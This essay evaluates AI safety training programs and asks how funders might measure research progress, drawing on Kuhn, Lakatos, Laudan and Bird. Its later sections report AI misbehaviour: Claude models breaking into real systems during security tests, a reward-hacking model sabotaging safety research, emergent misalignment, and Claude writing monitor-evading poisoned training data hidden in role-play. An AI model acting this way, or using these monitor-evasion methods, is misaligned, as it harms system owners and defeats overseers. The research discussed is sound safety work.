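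That is an important limit on the audit, which covered only what programs publish, not everything they or their funders know. But a private investigation doesn't help other donors, and outsiders can't check whether it compared fellows with anyone else. Kidd thought Coefficient Giving's staff might do this work better than independent evaluators who didn't understand the research. Several readers disagreed, and one pointed out that choosing good grants and measuring a program's effect are different skills. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, and would have offered to fund one if MATS didn't have an obvious conflict of interest.

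Kidd's main defence was that MATS exists to get talented people into the field faster, including some who would have entered it anyway. It picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably have gone elsewhere if they had a better offer. This is a good reason to think fellows gain something from MATS, though it doesn't show how much. An evaluator can also measure speed by comparing how long fellows and similar applicants take to find their first job in the field.

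The audit quickly prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training camps, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next camp.

### Did the employer gain anyone?

A program adds a researcher to the field only if the person wouldn't have got the job otherwise and the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good. Alumni surveys cover only the first condition, and the auditor found that none of the 17 programs had published anything on the second. The closest evidence came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which an employer hired a candidate it hadn't been considering before 80,000 Hours recommended them.

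The second condition matters most where good applicants are plentiful. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Employers have much more trouble finding experienced researchers and managers than junior ones. A lab that hires a MATS graduate for a junior post may therefore have had another candidate who was nearly as good. But Żurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Either strong applicants are scarcer than you would infer from the acceptance rates, or programs select so unreliably that they turn good people away.

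Readers of the audit pointed out benefits that a count of filled jobs would miss. Employers have less vetting to do when a candidate has already been selected for a competitive program. Alumni who start an organisation also create jobs rather than filling an existing one. MATS says that 10 percent of its alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active.

Employers could supply much of the missing evidence. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who else reached the final round and what they would have done without the person they hired. Records of how long jobs stay open and how often employers readvertise them would help show where more trained people are needed.

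### Following the people who just missed

Most of these programs already have records of a possible comparison group, the applicants who narrowly missed an offer. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program. Around 600 reached the final stage, about 120 received offers and another 63 went on a waiting list (MATS, 2026). Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be similar, so any large difference in their later careers is probably due to the program.

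In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, MATS looks up the 60 applicants it narrowly accepted and the 60 it narrowly rejected.

| | Just admitted | Just missed |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | 60 | 60 |
| Working in AI safety 18 months later | 42 (70%) | 33 (55%) |

MATS could truthfully report that 70 percent of these fellows work in the field. But 55 percent of the near-misses do too, so the program's effect is about 15 percentage points, or 9 people out of 60.

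The people who got in will still be slightly stronger on average. A method called regression discontinuity corrects for this. The evaluator plots each outcome against the application score, then fits one line to the applicants below the cutoff and another to those above it. If the program has no effect, the lines should meet at the cutoff, and any gap between them there is the estimated effect. Researchers have used the method to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

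MATS's own data suggest that applicants near the admission cutoff are hard to tell apart. In three earlier rounds, information from the applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings. The scores are better at identifying weak applicants, since mentors rarely chose anyone near the bottom of the final 600.

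Small sample sizes are the biggest obstacle. With 60 people in each group, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −2 to 32 points. Combining five rounds of the same size would narrow the range to between 7 and 23 points. Most programs are much smaller than MATS and would have to pool their data.

Rejected applicants also join other programs. If 20 of the 33 near-misses who reached the field did another fellowship first, the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the alternatives, not the total effect of training. If none of those 20 would have reached the field without a program, only 13 of the 60 would have done so untrained, and fellowships as a whole might be adding 29 people for every 60 places. A funder deciding on a grant to MATS needs the estimate of 9 extra people, while one deciding how much to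 spend on training overall needs a figure closer to 29.

Someone who just misses one round can also reapply and may get into the next. Evaluators normally leave them in the group that missed, which makes the program look less effective than it is. MATS has no single cutoff because each mentor or team ranks its own applicants, so an evaluator would have to compare the last person each one chose with the first it passed over. People sent in their details to apply for a place, so a program may need their permission, or another legal basis, to use those details in a study.

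A member of ML4Good's team objected that a training camp might take 15 people and expect the best three to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th, who wasn't admitted, wouldn't measure the camp's effect on those three, however much data the study had. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the biggest difference near the cutoff. Both could be right, and the study would still answer the narrower question of whether a program should offer more places.

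One reader proposed a more rigorous test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, that results would take 6 to 18 months, and that AI may reach human-level ability within a few years. These are serious objections to random selection, but they don't apply to looking up people who applied in 2023, which wouldn't change any program or delay anyone's research.

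### Quality-adjusted research years

Even a perfect comparison would show only how many people a program added. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building, published models meant to estimate how much useful research a program adds. The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at the peak of their career, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

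The formula for one participant is:

QARYs = S × A × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60 years

S is the value of the person's role, which is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student. A is their ability compared with the average. Inside the integral, h is the time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is a discount that makes research 20 percent less valuable for each year of delay, and q is the chance that they are still in AI. The program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it, so the model includes counterfactual impact.

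In one example, the modellers imagined paying a talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year researching trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone has planted in an AI system. They gave the scientist's ability and the topic's relevance weights of 10 each, and assumed that the scientist would otherwise have done research with a relevance of zero. Multiplying the weights gives 100, and small reductions for timing and productivity bring that down to 84. One year of one person's work therefore counts as 84 research years, or about 170 per $1 million. If both weights were 1, the same year would count as 0.84 research years.

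Changes like these can easily reverse a comparison between programs. In the published results, a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference produced 150 QARYs, while the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million program for high school students, produced 43. The event therefore produced about 6,000 times as many QARYs per dollar. The modellers called most of their inputs first guesses, and calculated that switching between two reasonable views of relevance could change a program's result by a factor of 1,000. Holton, who wrote Arb's assessment, estimated that AI Safety Camp produced 333 QARYs per $1 million, then cut the figure to about 75 after a reader pointed out the discount.

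The Center for AI Safety presented the models as a way to start a discussion and find out where people disagree, and they work well for that. Two funders who rank programs differently can use them to see whether they disagree about costs, people or topics. Surveys and comparison groups can improve the estimates of how many people a program adds and how long they stay, but they can't show that one topic is ten times as relevant as another. That would require knowing which lines of research will turn out to make AI safer.

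## Which measures can tell intellectual progress from growth?

Counting the researchers a program has added doesn't show a funder whether they have discovered anything. To judge that, the funder needs a view of what scientific progress is. *What Does Scientific Progress Mean Anyway*, an essay from the American think tank AEI, warns that without such a view, reforms of science funding will be "shots in the dark".

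Philosophers disagree about what counts as intellectual progress, but their debate leaves out many of the measures funders publish. In *Understanding scientific progress* (2021), Finnur Dellsén points out that a discipline can improve by receiving more money or escaping harmful outside influence, but that neither is scientific progress, which concerns how well theories and other descriptions represent the world. Dellsén also distinguishes what constitutes progress from what only promotes it. For example, a new concept may promote progress by helping someone state a better theory later. More money and more researchers can also promote progress, but only if they lead to findings.

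### What four philosophers would count

In "The Resolution of Revolutions" and the next chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn treats the solved problem as the unit of scientific achievement. Researchers in a mature science share exemplars, past solutions used as models for new ones, so they can tell when someone has solved a problem. An observer who followed Kuhn would count the problems solved to that standard. In a field without shared exemplars, rival schools question each other's foundations, and Kuhn thought this made evidence of progress very hard to find except within each school.

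Painting shows how much a shared goal matters. For centuries people assumed that painters aimed to represent nature, so critics such as Vasari could record foreshortening and the use of light and shade as successive advances. Once painters gave up that goal, the gap between art and science became much wider.

Kuhn also gives a reason to expect slow progress in AI safety. Scientists can usually choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Alignment researchers are more like engineers and many doctors, who have to work on whatever is urgent, even if they lack the tools.

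Imre Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, feared that Kuhn had left no way to judge a theory except by "the number, faith and vocal energy of its supporters". He proposed judging a series of theories by whether each new version predicts a novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible, and whether some of these predictions come true. He called a series that met this standard progressive and one that failed it degenerating. Someone who already knows of one white swan makes no progress by concluding that all swans are white, since that leads only to more white swans. An observer using his standard would count surprising predictions that came true. Anyone can check immediately whether a theory makes a new prediction, but confirming the prediction may take indefinitely long.

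Larry Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, also counts solved problems, but gives some more weight than others. *Progress in Measurement Theory* describes his measure as the number and importance of the problems a theory solves, minus its anomalies (observations it can't explain) and its conceptual problems. A theory doesn't have to be true to solve a problem. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, although it put the Earth at the centre.

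Noretta Koertge, who criticised Laudan in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, thought this would make every crank successful. Laudan answered that solving one problem doesn't make a theory acceptable, because scientists compare its whole record with those of its rivals. But he conceded that he lacked clear criteria for telling problems apart and weighting them, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to score theories. Suppose a theory solves one important problem worth 5 points and six minor ones worth 1 point each, and has anomalies that subtract 4 points. Its score is 7. If a critic counts the six minor problems as one, the score drops to 2.

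In *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007), Alexander Bird argues that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. A claim counts as knowledge in this sense only if it is true and people believe it for good reasons, so a lucky guess adds nothing. An observer who followed Bird would count well-supported true claims.

In *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem*, Dellsén and Norton object that science often advances by replacing one false theory with a better one. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, and Niels Bohr later described electrons circling a nucleus at fixed energy levels. Bohr's model was a great advance, but it was also false, so nobody could know it to be true. Bird replies that scientists can know that a theory is approximately true. Dellsén and Norton doubt that many scientists have precise beliefs about how close to the truth a theory is.

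A count of true claims would also include useless ones. Dellsén, arguing against a different account, mentions that margarine consumption in the United States closely tracked the divorce rate in Maine from 2000 to 2009. The correlation is real, but it doesn't help anyone understand margarine consumption or divorce.

### How they would judge a young field

Three hypothetical results in alignment show where the philosophers differ. In the first, a team predicts that a training method will teach models to hide their mistakes. Other researchers don't expect this, but an experiment confirms it. In the second, a team shows that a popular theory of why models deceive people is false but has no replacement for it. In the third, a team shows that researchers have been using the word "deception" for two different things.

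All four philosophers could give credit for the prediction, though Kuhn might see progress only within the team's own school, and Laudan would ask how important the problem was. They would disagree more about the false theory. Bird counts learning that a claim is false as a gain in knowledge. Lakatos held that nobody has refuted a theory until a better one exists, so he would wait for a better theory before giving credit.

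Laudan would give the most credit for clarifying the word "deception", because he thought resolving conceptual problems was central to progress. Lakatos dismissed new interpretations that change only the language and predict nothing. Dellsén would probably say that the clarification promotes progress but is not itself progress.

This disagreement matters in a field whose members don't yet share basic concepts. A funder that counted only successful predictions would undervalue work on those concepts. If it counted every new definition, it could report progress for years without anyone making a testable claim. It would do better to credit a new concept provisionally, then check a few years later whether anyone had used it to solve a problem or make a prediction.

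Laudan also distinguishes pursuing a theory from accepting it. He argues that in the sixteenth century it was reasonable to work on Copernicus's theory but not yet to accept it, and that the same was true of continental drift in the 1930s. A funder can likewise pay for an unproven research agenda without presenting it as a success.

### Two tests for any number

None of these philosophers would count money, staff or papers as progress in themselves. Their theories are too different to combine into one formula, but a funder can ask two plain questions about any measure:

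1. Could this number rise if researchers had settled no question?
2. Could researchers settle a question without this number rising?

Here, a question counts as settled when the public evidence is strong enough that a competent sceptic must either accept the answer or find a fault in that evidence. The evidence has to be public because, as Dellsén argues, progress depends on information that people in general can use. A result that an AI company keeps private may improve its products, but other researchers can't check it or build on it. A settled answer can still turn out to be wrong, as Newton's physics did.

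A yes to the first question means that a rise in the number doesn't prove the field has learned anything, and a yes to the second means that a flat number doesn't prove it hasn't.

| Measure | Could it rise with nothing settled? | Could researchers settle a question without it rising? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes. A funder can simply approve larger budgets | Yes. A team can find the answer on its existing grant |
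| Organisations | Yes. Founders need money and staff, not findings | Yes. An existing group can do the work |
| FTEs | Yes. New staff count from their first day | Yes. Current staff can do the work |
| Course graduates | Yes. Students mostly learn what others already know | Yes. Researchers don't need new graduates for every result |
| Papers | Yes. A paper can leave its question open | Rarely. Someone usually writes up an important result |
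| Conference acceptances | Yes. Conferences accept more papers as they grow | Yes. The result may appear in a report or blog post |
| Citations | Yes. More authors produce more citations | Sometimes. People stop citing results that everyone knows |
| Agreement in surveys | Yes. People who disagree may leave the field | Yes. A result can break up a mistaken consensus |
| Successful replications | Seldom, if an independent team tests a result that people doubted | Yes. A failed replication can settle a question too |
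| Refuted claims | Seldom, if respected researchers really held the claim | Yes. The evidence may support the claim |
| Advance predictions that come true | Seldom, if rival researchers expected something else | Yes. Some discoveries surprise everyone |
| Methods that outsiders adopt | Sometimes. Outsiders may follow a fashion or a regulation | Yes. Many answers don't produce a method |
| Items closed on published problem lists | Seldom, if the list set the standard of proof in advance | Yes. Nobody may have thought to list the question |

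No measure passes both tests. The first six can rise while researchers learn nothing, so they measure growth. Replications, refuted claims, predictions and closed problems are much harder to increase without learning something, but each misses a lot of progress. Counts of refuted claims leave out the claims that turn out to be right, predictions leave out surprises, and problem lists leave out questions that nobody thought of. A funder therefore needs several of these measures, and shouldn't treat a low count on any one of them as failure.

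The conditions in the table matter as much as the measures. A researcher can make ten correct predictions a year by predicting what everyone expects. To prevent this, a funder could also collect forecasts from rival researchers and compare their Brier scores, the measure of error that Coefficient Giving's staff used for their own forecasts. Suppose one team gives an event an 80 percent chance and its rivals give it 20 percent. If the event happens, the team scores 0.04 and the rivals score 0.64. That gap is much better evidence for the team's theory than a correct prediction that everyone made.

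Predictions made in advance are also a safer measure than the ones Lakatos allowed. His "predictions" could include facts that people already knew, and it is easier to fit a theory to a known result than to the result of an experiment nobody has run.

Whoever writes a problem list should let someone other than the grantee decide when an item is closed, and should report reopened items. Dellsén notes that a field can advance on one topic while losing ground on another, and a single total would hide the loss.

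### Citations

People often cite papers they find useful, but the number of citations also depends on how many people are writing papers. A cumulative total, such as the 12,300 citations that MATS reports, can keep rising after a program has stopped producing useful work.

The example below compares two imaginary papers. It uses the real numbers of safety papers from the three machine learning conferences, but invented citations. It assumes each new safety paper cites five safety papers from the year before.

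| | Paper A, from 2021 | Paper B, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers published in the same year | 31 | 370 |
| Safety papers published in the next year | 48 | 744 |
| Citations from the next year's papers | 12 | 93 |
| Share of the next year's papers that cite it | 25% | 12.5% |
| Average citations for a safety paper from the same year | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Citations compared with that average | 1.6 times | 9.3 times |

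Paper B has nearly eight times as many citations as Paper A, but only half as large a share of the field cites it. Many more papers were being published when Paper B came out, and its citation count is much further above the average for its time than Paper A's was. The share shows how widely the field uses a paper, and the comparison with the average shows how unusual the paper was for its time, so the right adjustment depends on which of these a funder wants to know.

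Both adjustments remove the effect of growth, but neither can show whether the field as a whole has advanced. Each paper is scored against the average for its year, so the average score is always 1, whether researchers made ten discoveries that year or none.

The adjusted figures also don't show why people cited a paper. Some may have cited it to point out a mistake, and others because a reviewer told them to. A funder could learn more by randomly sampling 50 papers that cite a result and checking how many would have to change their conclusions if the result were wrong.

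### Agreement among experts

Agreement is even harder to interpret, because a field should reach agreement when it settles questions. Kuhn thought that researchers stop worrying about whether their field is a science once they agree about its past and present accomplishments. He also wrote that if authority alone decided between rival theories, particularly authority from outside the profession, the result might be a revolution but would not be a scientific one.

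Laudan's extreme example is Trofim Lysenko, the biologist whom Stalin's government supported. Accepting Lysenko's theories might have helped someone's career in the Soviet Union, but that wasn't a good reason to believe them. A dominant funder can have a milder effect even if everyone is sincere. Suppose 50 researchers favour one approach to alignment and 50 favour another. The main funder prefers the first approach and pays for 60 new researchers who agree, while 30 supporters of the second leave for lack of money. Support for the first approach rises from 50 to 85 percent without anyone changing their mind.

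A survey can separate these causes if it follows the same people over time, including those who leave. It should also include a question for anyone who changed their mind about what persuaded them. If former opponents cite the same experiment, evidence probably changed their minds. Comparing researchers who depend on the main funder with those who don't would also help.

Kuhn's remark about accomplishments suggests another question that a surveyor could put to researchers from rival schools: what are the five most important things the field has learned? Each researcher would answer separately. If their lists had little in common, that would suggest that any progress was still confined to the schools. If the lists overlapped more after five years, that would be a better sign of progress than agreement about which approach is most promising, because judging an approach's promise is partly a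 guess about the future.

The surveyor needs to start before a dispute is over. Kuhn observed that the winning side always sees its victory as progress and is well placed to ensure that future members of the field do too. The surveyor doesn't need to wait for unanimity, though. Kuhn thought that a few people usually hold out, and that historians can't identify a moment when their resistance becomes illogical.

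### When a measure becomes a target

Even a good measure can stop working once money depends on it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities use it to control something, which became known as Goodhart's law. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a number to make decisions about social programs, the more they are tempted to corrupt it and the more it distorts the work it should measure. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors for raising schoolchildren's test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific test questions.

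The same thing could happen to a count of research papers. At first the count roughly measures how much work people are doing, because nobody has much reason to inflate it. Then a funder starts to reward it, and some researchers find they can split one study into three papers. They win more grants, so others have to copy them or lose money. In the end the count mostly measures who is good at producing papers, even if nobody cheats. AI safety researchers study the same problem in machines and call it reward hacking.

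The better measures in the table can be gamed too. If a funder paid for replications, researchers could repeat experiments that nobody doubted. Paying for refutations would encourage them to attack weak claims, and paying for closed problems would encourage them to write lists of easy ones. Money can also affect how candidly grantees report their results, as the evaluators of the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear grants suspected.

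A funder can slow this decay by using the numbers to judge its own strategy rather than to decide which grants to renew. It can also pick 20 finished grants at random each year and pay outside experts to read the work closely. Grantees wouldn't know in advance which grants would be picked, and impressing a critical reader is harder than raising a count.

### Isn't growth itself a sign of progress?

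Able people usually have other choices, so their decision to join a field might show that they expect to make discoveries there. Laudan's theory gives this argument some support. According to Barbara von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), he considered it rational to pursue a research tradition if it was progressing faster than its rivals. Kuhn similarly describes how, as supporters of a new paradigm develop it, other scientists become convinced that it is fruitful, and the numbers of experiments, articles and books grow.

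In Kuhn's description, though, scientists join because they have seen what the new approach can do. People also join AI safety for other reasons, and one of the main ones is that they think the problem is urgent. Someone who fears a catastrophe may join because the field has achieved so little. Von Eckardt also criticised Laudan's rule, focusing on the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

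Funders weaken the signal further when they pay people to join. Suppose a new subject has an even chance of being promising. If able people join 80 percent of promising subjects and 20 percent of unpromising ones, their arrival raises the chance that this one is promising from 50 to 80 percent. Now suppose generous fellowships raise the share of unpromising subjects that able people join from 20 to 60 percent. Their arrival then raises the chance to only 57 percent.

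Growth can be weak evidence that a field is promising. The evidence is stronger when established researchers move into the field without a fellowship or a pay rise. A funder could ask these researchers which results persuaded them to move. If several named the same result, the funder could have it checked, and would learn more from that than from counting the people who had joined.

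## What does the record of alignment research itself show?

It is hard for a field to build up a record of resolved problems and refuted claims without learning something. Alignment researchers have published lists of open problems since 2016, so anyone can check what happened to each problem.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) named four broad areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the institutions and computer systems around AI. By 2024 the main concern was large language models, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) listed 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions about them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*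 (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) covered only interpretability. The lists aren't fully independent, since John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, for example, helped write both the 2016 and 2021 papers.

### The 2016 problems, ten years later

| Problem in 2016 | On the later lists | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | Recast in 2021 as a need for cautious agents that prefer reversible actions | Open |
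| Reward hacking: the robot covers its camera so that it sees no mess | Renamed "proxy gaming" in 2021 | Open, with a partial remedy |
| Scalable oversight: people can't check every decision the robot makes | Part of the 2024 challenge on evaluating models | Open, in a harder form |
| Distributional shift: habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Joined in 2021 by deliberate attacks, and in 2024 by jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its rules | Open |
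| Safe exploration: the robot tries putting a wet mop in a socket | Not one of the main problems in 2021 or 2024 | Mostly dropped |

Side effects were hard even to define. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, but such a robot would also try to stop people from changing things. They considered comparing its actions with doing nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box isn't safe. A mathematical measure of influence also failed, because it counts a button that cuts power to a million houses as only one bit of control.

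A problem that researchers once illustrated with an imaginary robot breaking a vase has since occurred on real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

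Researchers have learned more about reward hacking. When Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks, it learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, told 80,000 Hours that the model attempted sabotage when Anthropic used it to help with safety research. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour, and Anthropic now uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude. Others can use the method too, though it targets the spread of bad behaviour and not the cheating itself.

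Scalable oversight has become harder. In the 2016 example, a robot's owner could tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone but didn't want to answer a question about every object. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* deals with AI agents that do alignment research, where the people overseeing them may not know the right answer. It argues that people will find these agents' errors harder to spot than human researchers' errors.

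Safe exploration probably faded because language models learn first from text and only later by trial and error. Anwar and colleagues thought older lists missed many problems specific to these models, so some of the turnover in problems reflects a change in the technology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original definitions with real cases, looking for aspects of the harm that current frameworks leave out.

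The lists are poor measures of progress because they rarely specify what would count as solving a problem. Anwar and colleagues call their questions "fairly open-ended", each about the size of a graduate thesis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more useful in one respect, because it sorts problems partly by why they remain open. A problem that lacks scientific consensus needs research, but one that stems from a conflict with established risk management may need a decision by a company or regulator.

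### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers want to read a model's concepts directly from its internal activity. They can't do this by looking at single neurons, because each neuron responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the model's activity from a few of them at a time. In one common version, training minimises:

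‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active dictionary entries)

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would match a concept people could recognise, which might let them find deception inside a model even when its answers looked honest. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in an earlier progress update that scaling SAEs to larger models was one of its two main goals.

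In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed serious faults. When researchers replaced part of GPT-4's internal activity with a version rebuilt from 16 million dictionary entries, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10 percent of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues also discussed the theory that models represent concepts as straight-line directions, which Anwar and colleagues had questioned in 2024. They reported that researchers had shown the strongest form of the theory, that all concepts work this way, to be false for some models. This is one of the clearest cases on the lists where evidence ruled out an answer.

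The DeepMind team then asked whether SAEs helped with a practical task. In a 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors to recognise when a user of Google's Gemma 2 model wanted help with something harmful. They used 4,046 training examples, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from different sources with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words were in a dangerous instruction.

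The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's activity at one layer. It scored 0.999 on new examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detectors using about 20 SAE entries did almost as well on familiar examples but distinctly worse on new ones, and retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team had expected the probe to do well on familiar examples but the SAE detectors to cope better with new ones, because a detector built from a few entries would have less chance to learn accidental patterns.

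SAEs did help in one way. The team used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The team then fixed the data, which probably also helped the linear probe and so made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

Other groups found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding SAEs to those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising early results repeatedly "tricked" them, then disappeared when they looked harder for a strong competing method.

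Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Some researchers moved towards using lightweight tools on specific safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model, an approach described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability*. Researchers also continued to test SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on an artificial case in which all the true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features.

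### Is giving up a method progress?

The experiment is better evidence of progress than the decision to stop, which isn't progress in itself because researchers can also drop a method when it becomes unfashionable or its funding ends. The DeepMind team had invested heavily in SAEs. It stated what it expected, compared SAEs with a strong rival and published a result that went against its own work. Others can now choose a cheaper tool for detecting harmful requests, which Bird would count as progress, though Lakatos wouldn't yet.

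The result doesn't show that SAEs fail in general. Harmful intent may be a vague concept that no dictionary entry should match, and Smith and colleagues say that in hindsight they aren't sure even a perfect SAE would have beaten the probe. They also cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology.

The episode also shows that a method can become popular before researchers have tested it thoroughly. Kantamneni and colleagues found that relatively few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard alternatives. A funder that counted SAE papers in 2024 would have seen a thriving subject, but might have learned of the problem sooner by asking for a comparison with a linear probe.

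### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, to make it write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that one such model, when asked for three philosophical thoughts, answered that AI should enslave humans.

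The comparisons were the most informative part of the design. One of the researchers described them in a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Misbehaviour on many unrelated subjects |
| Secure code | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a stated reason | Almost no misalignment |
| Training to comply with harmful requests | A different pattern: the insecure-code model mostly refused such requests |

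The code in the third case was still insecure, so insecure code alone can't explain the result. The result also seems to depend on what the request implies about the model's behaviour.

Betley and colleagues call this finding a "coincidental discovery" from a project on whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and no problem list led directly to it. Anwar and colleagues had warned in general terms that fine-tuning generalises unpredictably, but Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found the specific result highly unexpected.

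Follow-up work came quickly. Turner and Soligo, then MATS fellows, helped produce new training data that caused the effect in models with 0.5 billion parameters, down from 32 billion. Their models gave coherent answers 99 percent of the time, up from 67 percent, which makes it less likely that the bad answers were just signs of a broken model. Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced the effect with dangerous medical advice in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a project for the final week of a training course.

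The size of the effect is more doubtful. A commenter on the post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* pointed out that one open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, gave misaligned answers only 4 to 6 percent of the time in the cleanest tests. The commenter argued that the larger headline figures depended on selected questions or on prompts that resembled the training data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the usual scoring method counts several kinds of answer that don't fit the definition of emergent misalignment. There is still good evidence that the effect exists, but these objections make its published rates an unreliable measure of danger.

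Researchers have a partial explanation for emergent misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find patterns inside models that correspond to misaligned "personas". One of these, a toxic persona, best predicted emergent misalignment. Sparse autoencoders thus proved useful for comparing models in the same year that DeepMind's team reduced its work on them. But Soligo (2025) listed major limitations of existing explanations, including weak theory and a lack of tests of their predictive power. *An Emergent Mirage* notes that most studies had followed models only as they became misaligned, so it was unclear how robustly they recover.

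### Harmless-looking data

By late 2026 researchers had turned to the practical question of whether a company can protect its models by screening training data for harmful content. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tests whether a model can carry behaviour that is good in one setting into another where it is bad. For example, a model that learns to share open-source code freely might then share a phone user's private data.

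*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to the company's own. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended similar contests in 2021, with researchers acting as both attackers and auditors to find hidden flaws.

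The attacker's success shows that passing this kind of monitor doesn't prove that data is safe. But the game favoured the attacker, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, so others might not be able to do this to a model the company releases.

*Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), a paper on training a model to state things it believes to be false, supports that conclusion with a different method. The researchers tested two kinds of false training data on seven facts, and only one kind misaligned the model. Two automated screens for harmfulness did not distinguish between the two kinds. They flagged at most 2.25 percent of the examples in any false-fact dataset, compared with 76 to 99 percent in datasets of bad medical or risky financial advice.

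In under two years, researchers followed up an accidental observation with controlled comparisons, identified part of the mechanism, and found a specific weakness in a defence that companies use. They still can't reliably predict which harmless-looking data will cause trouble, and that would be a good item for the next problem list.

### How far do researchers agree?

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research. It ranked the areas by promise, defined as importance multiplied by tractability, with a maximum score of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten involved better tests for dangerous capabilities.

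The formula favours work that researchers can start now. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one that scores 3.5 and 4 gets 14. Experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, so an area can rank low even if they thought it was important. The ranking also doesn't show how much the experts agreed. An area averages 3 whether every expert gives it 3 or half give it 5 and half give it 1.

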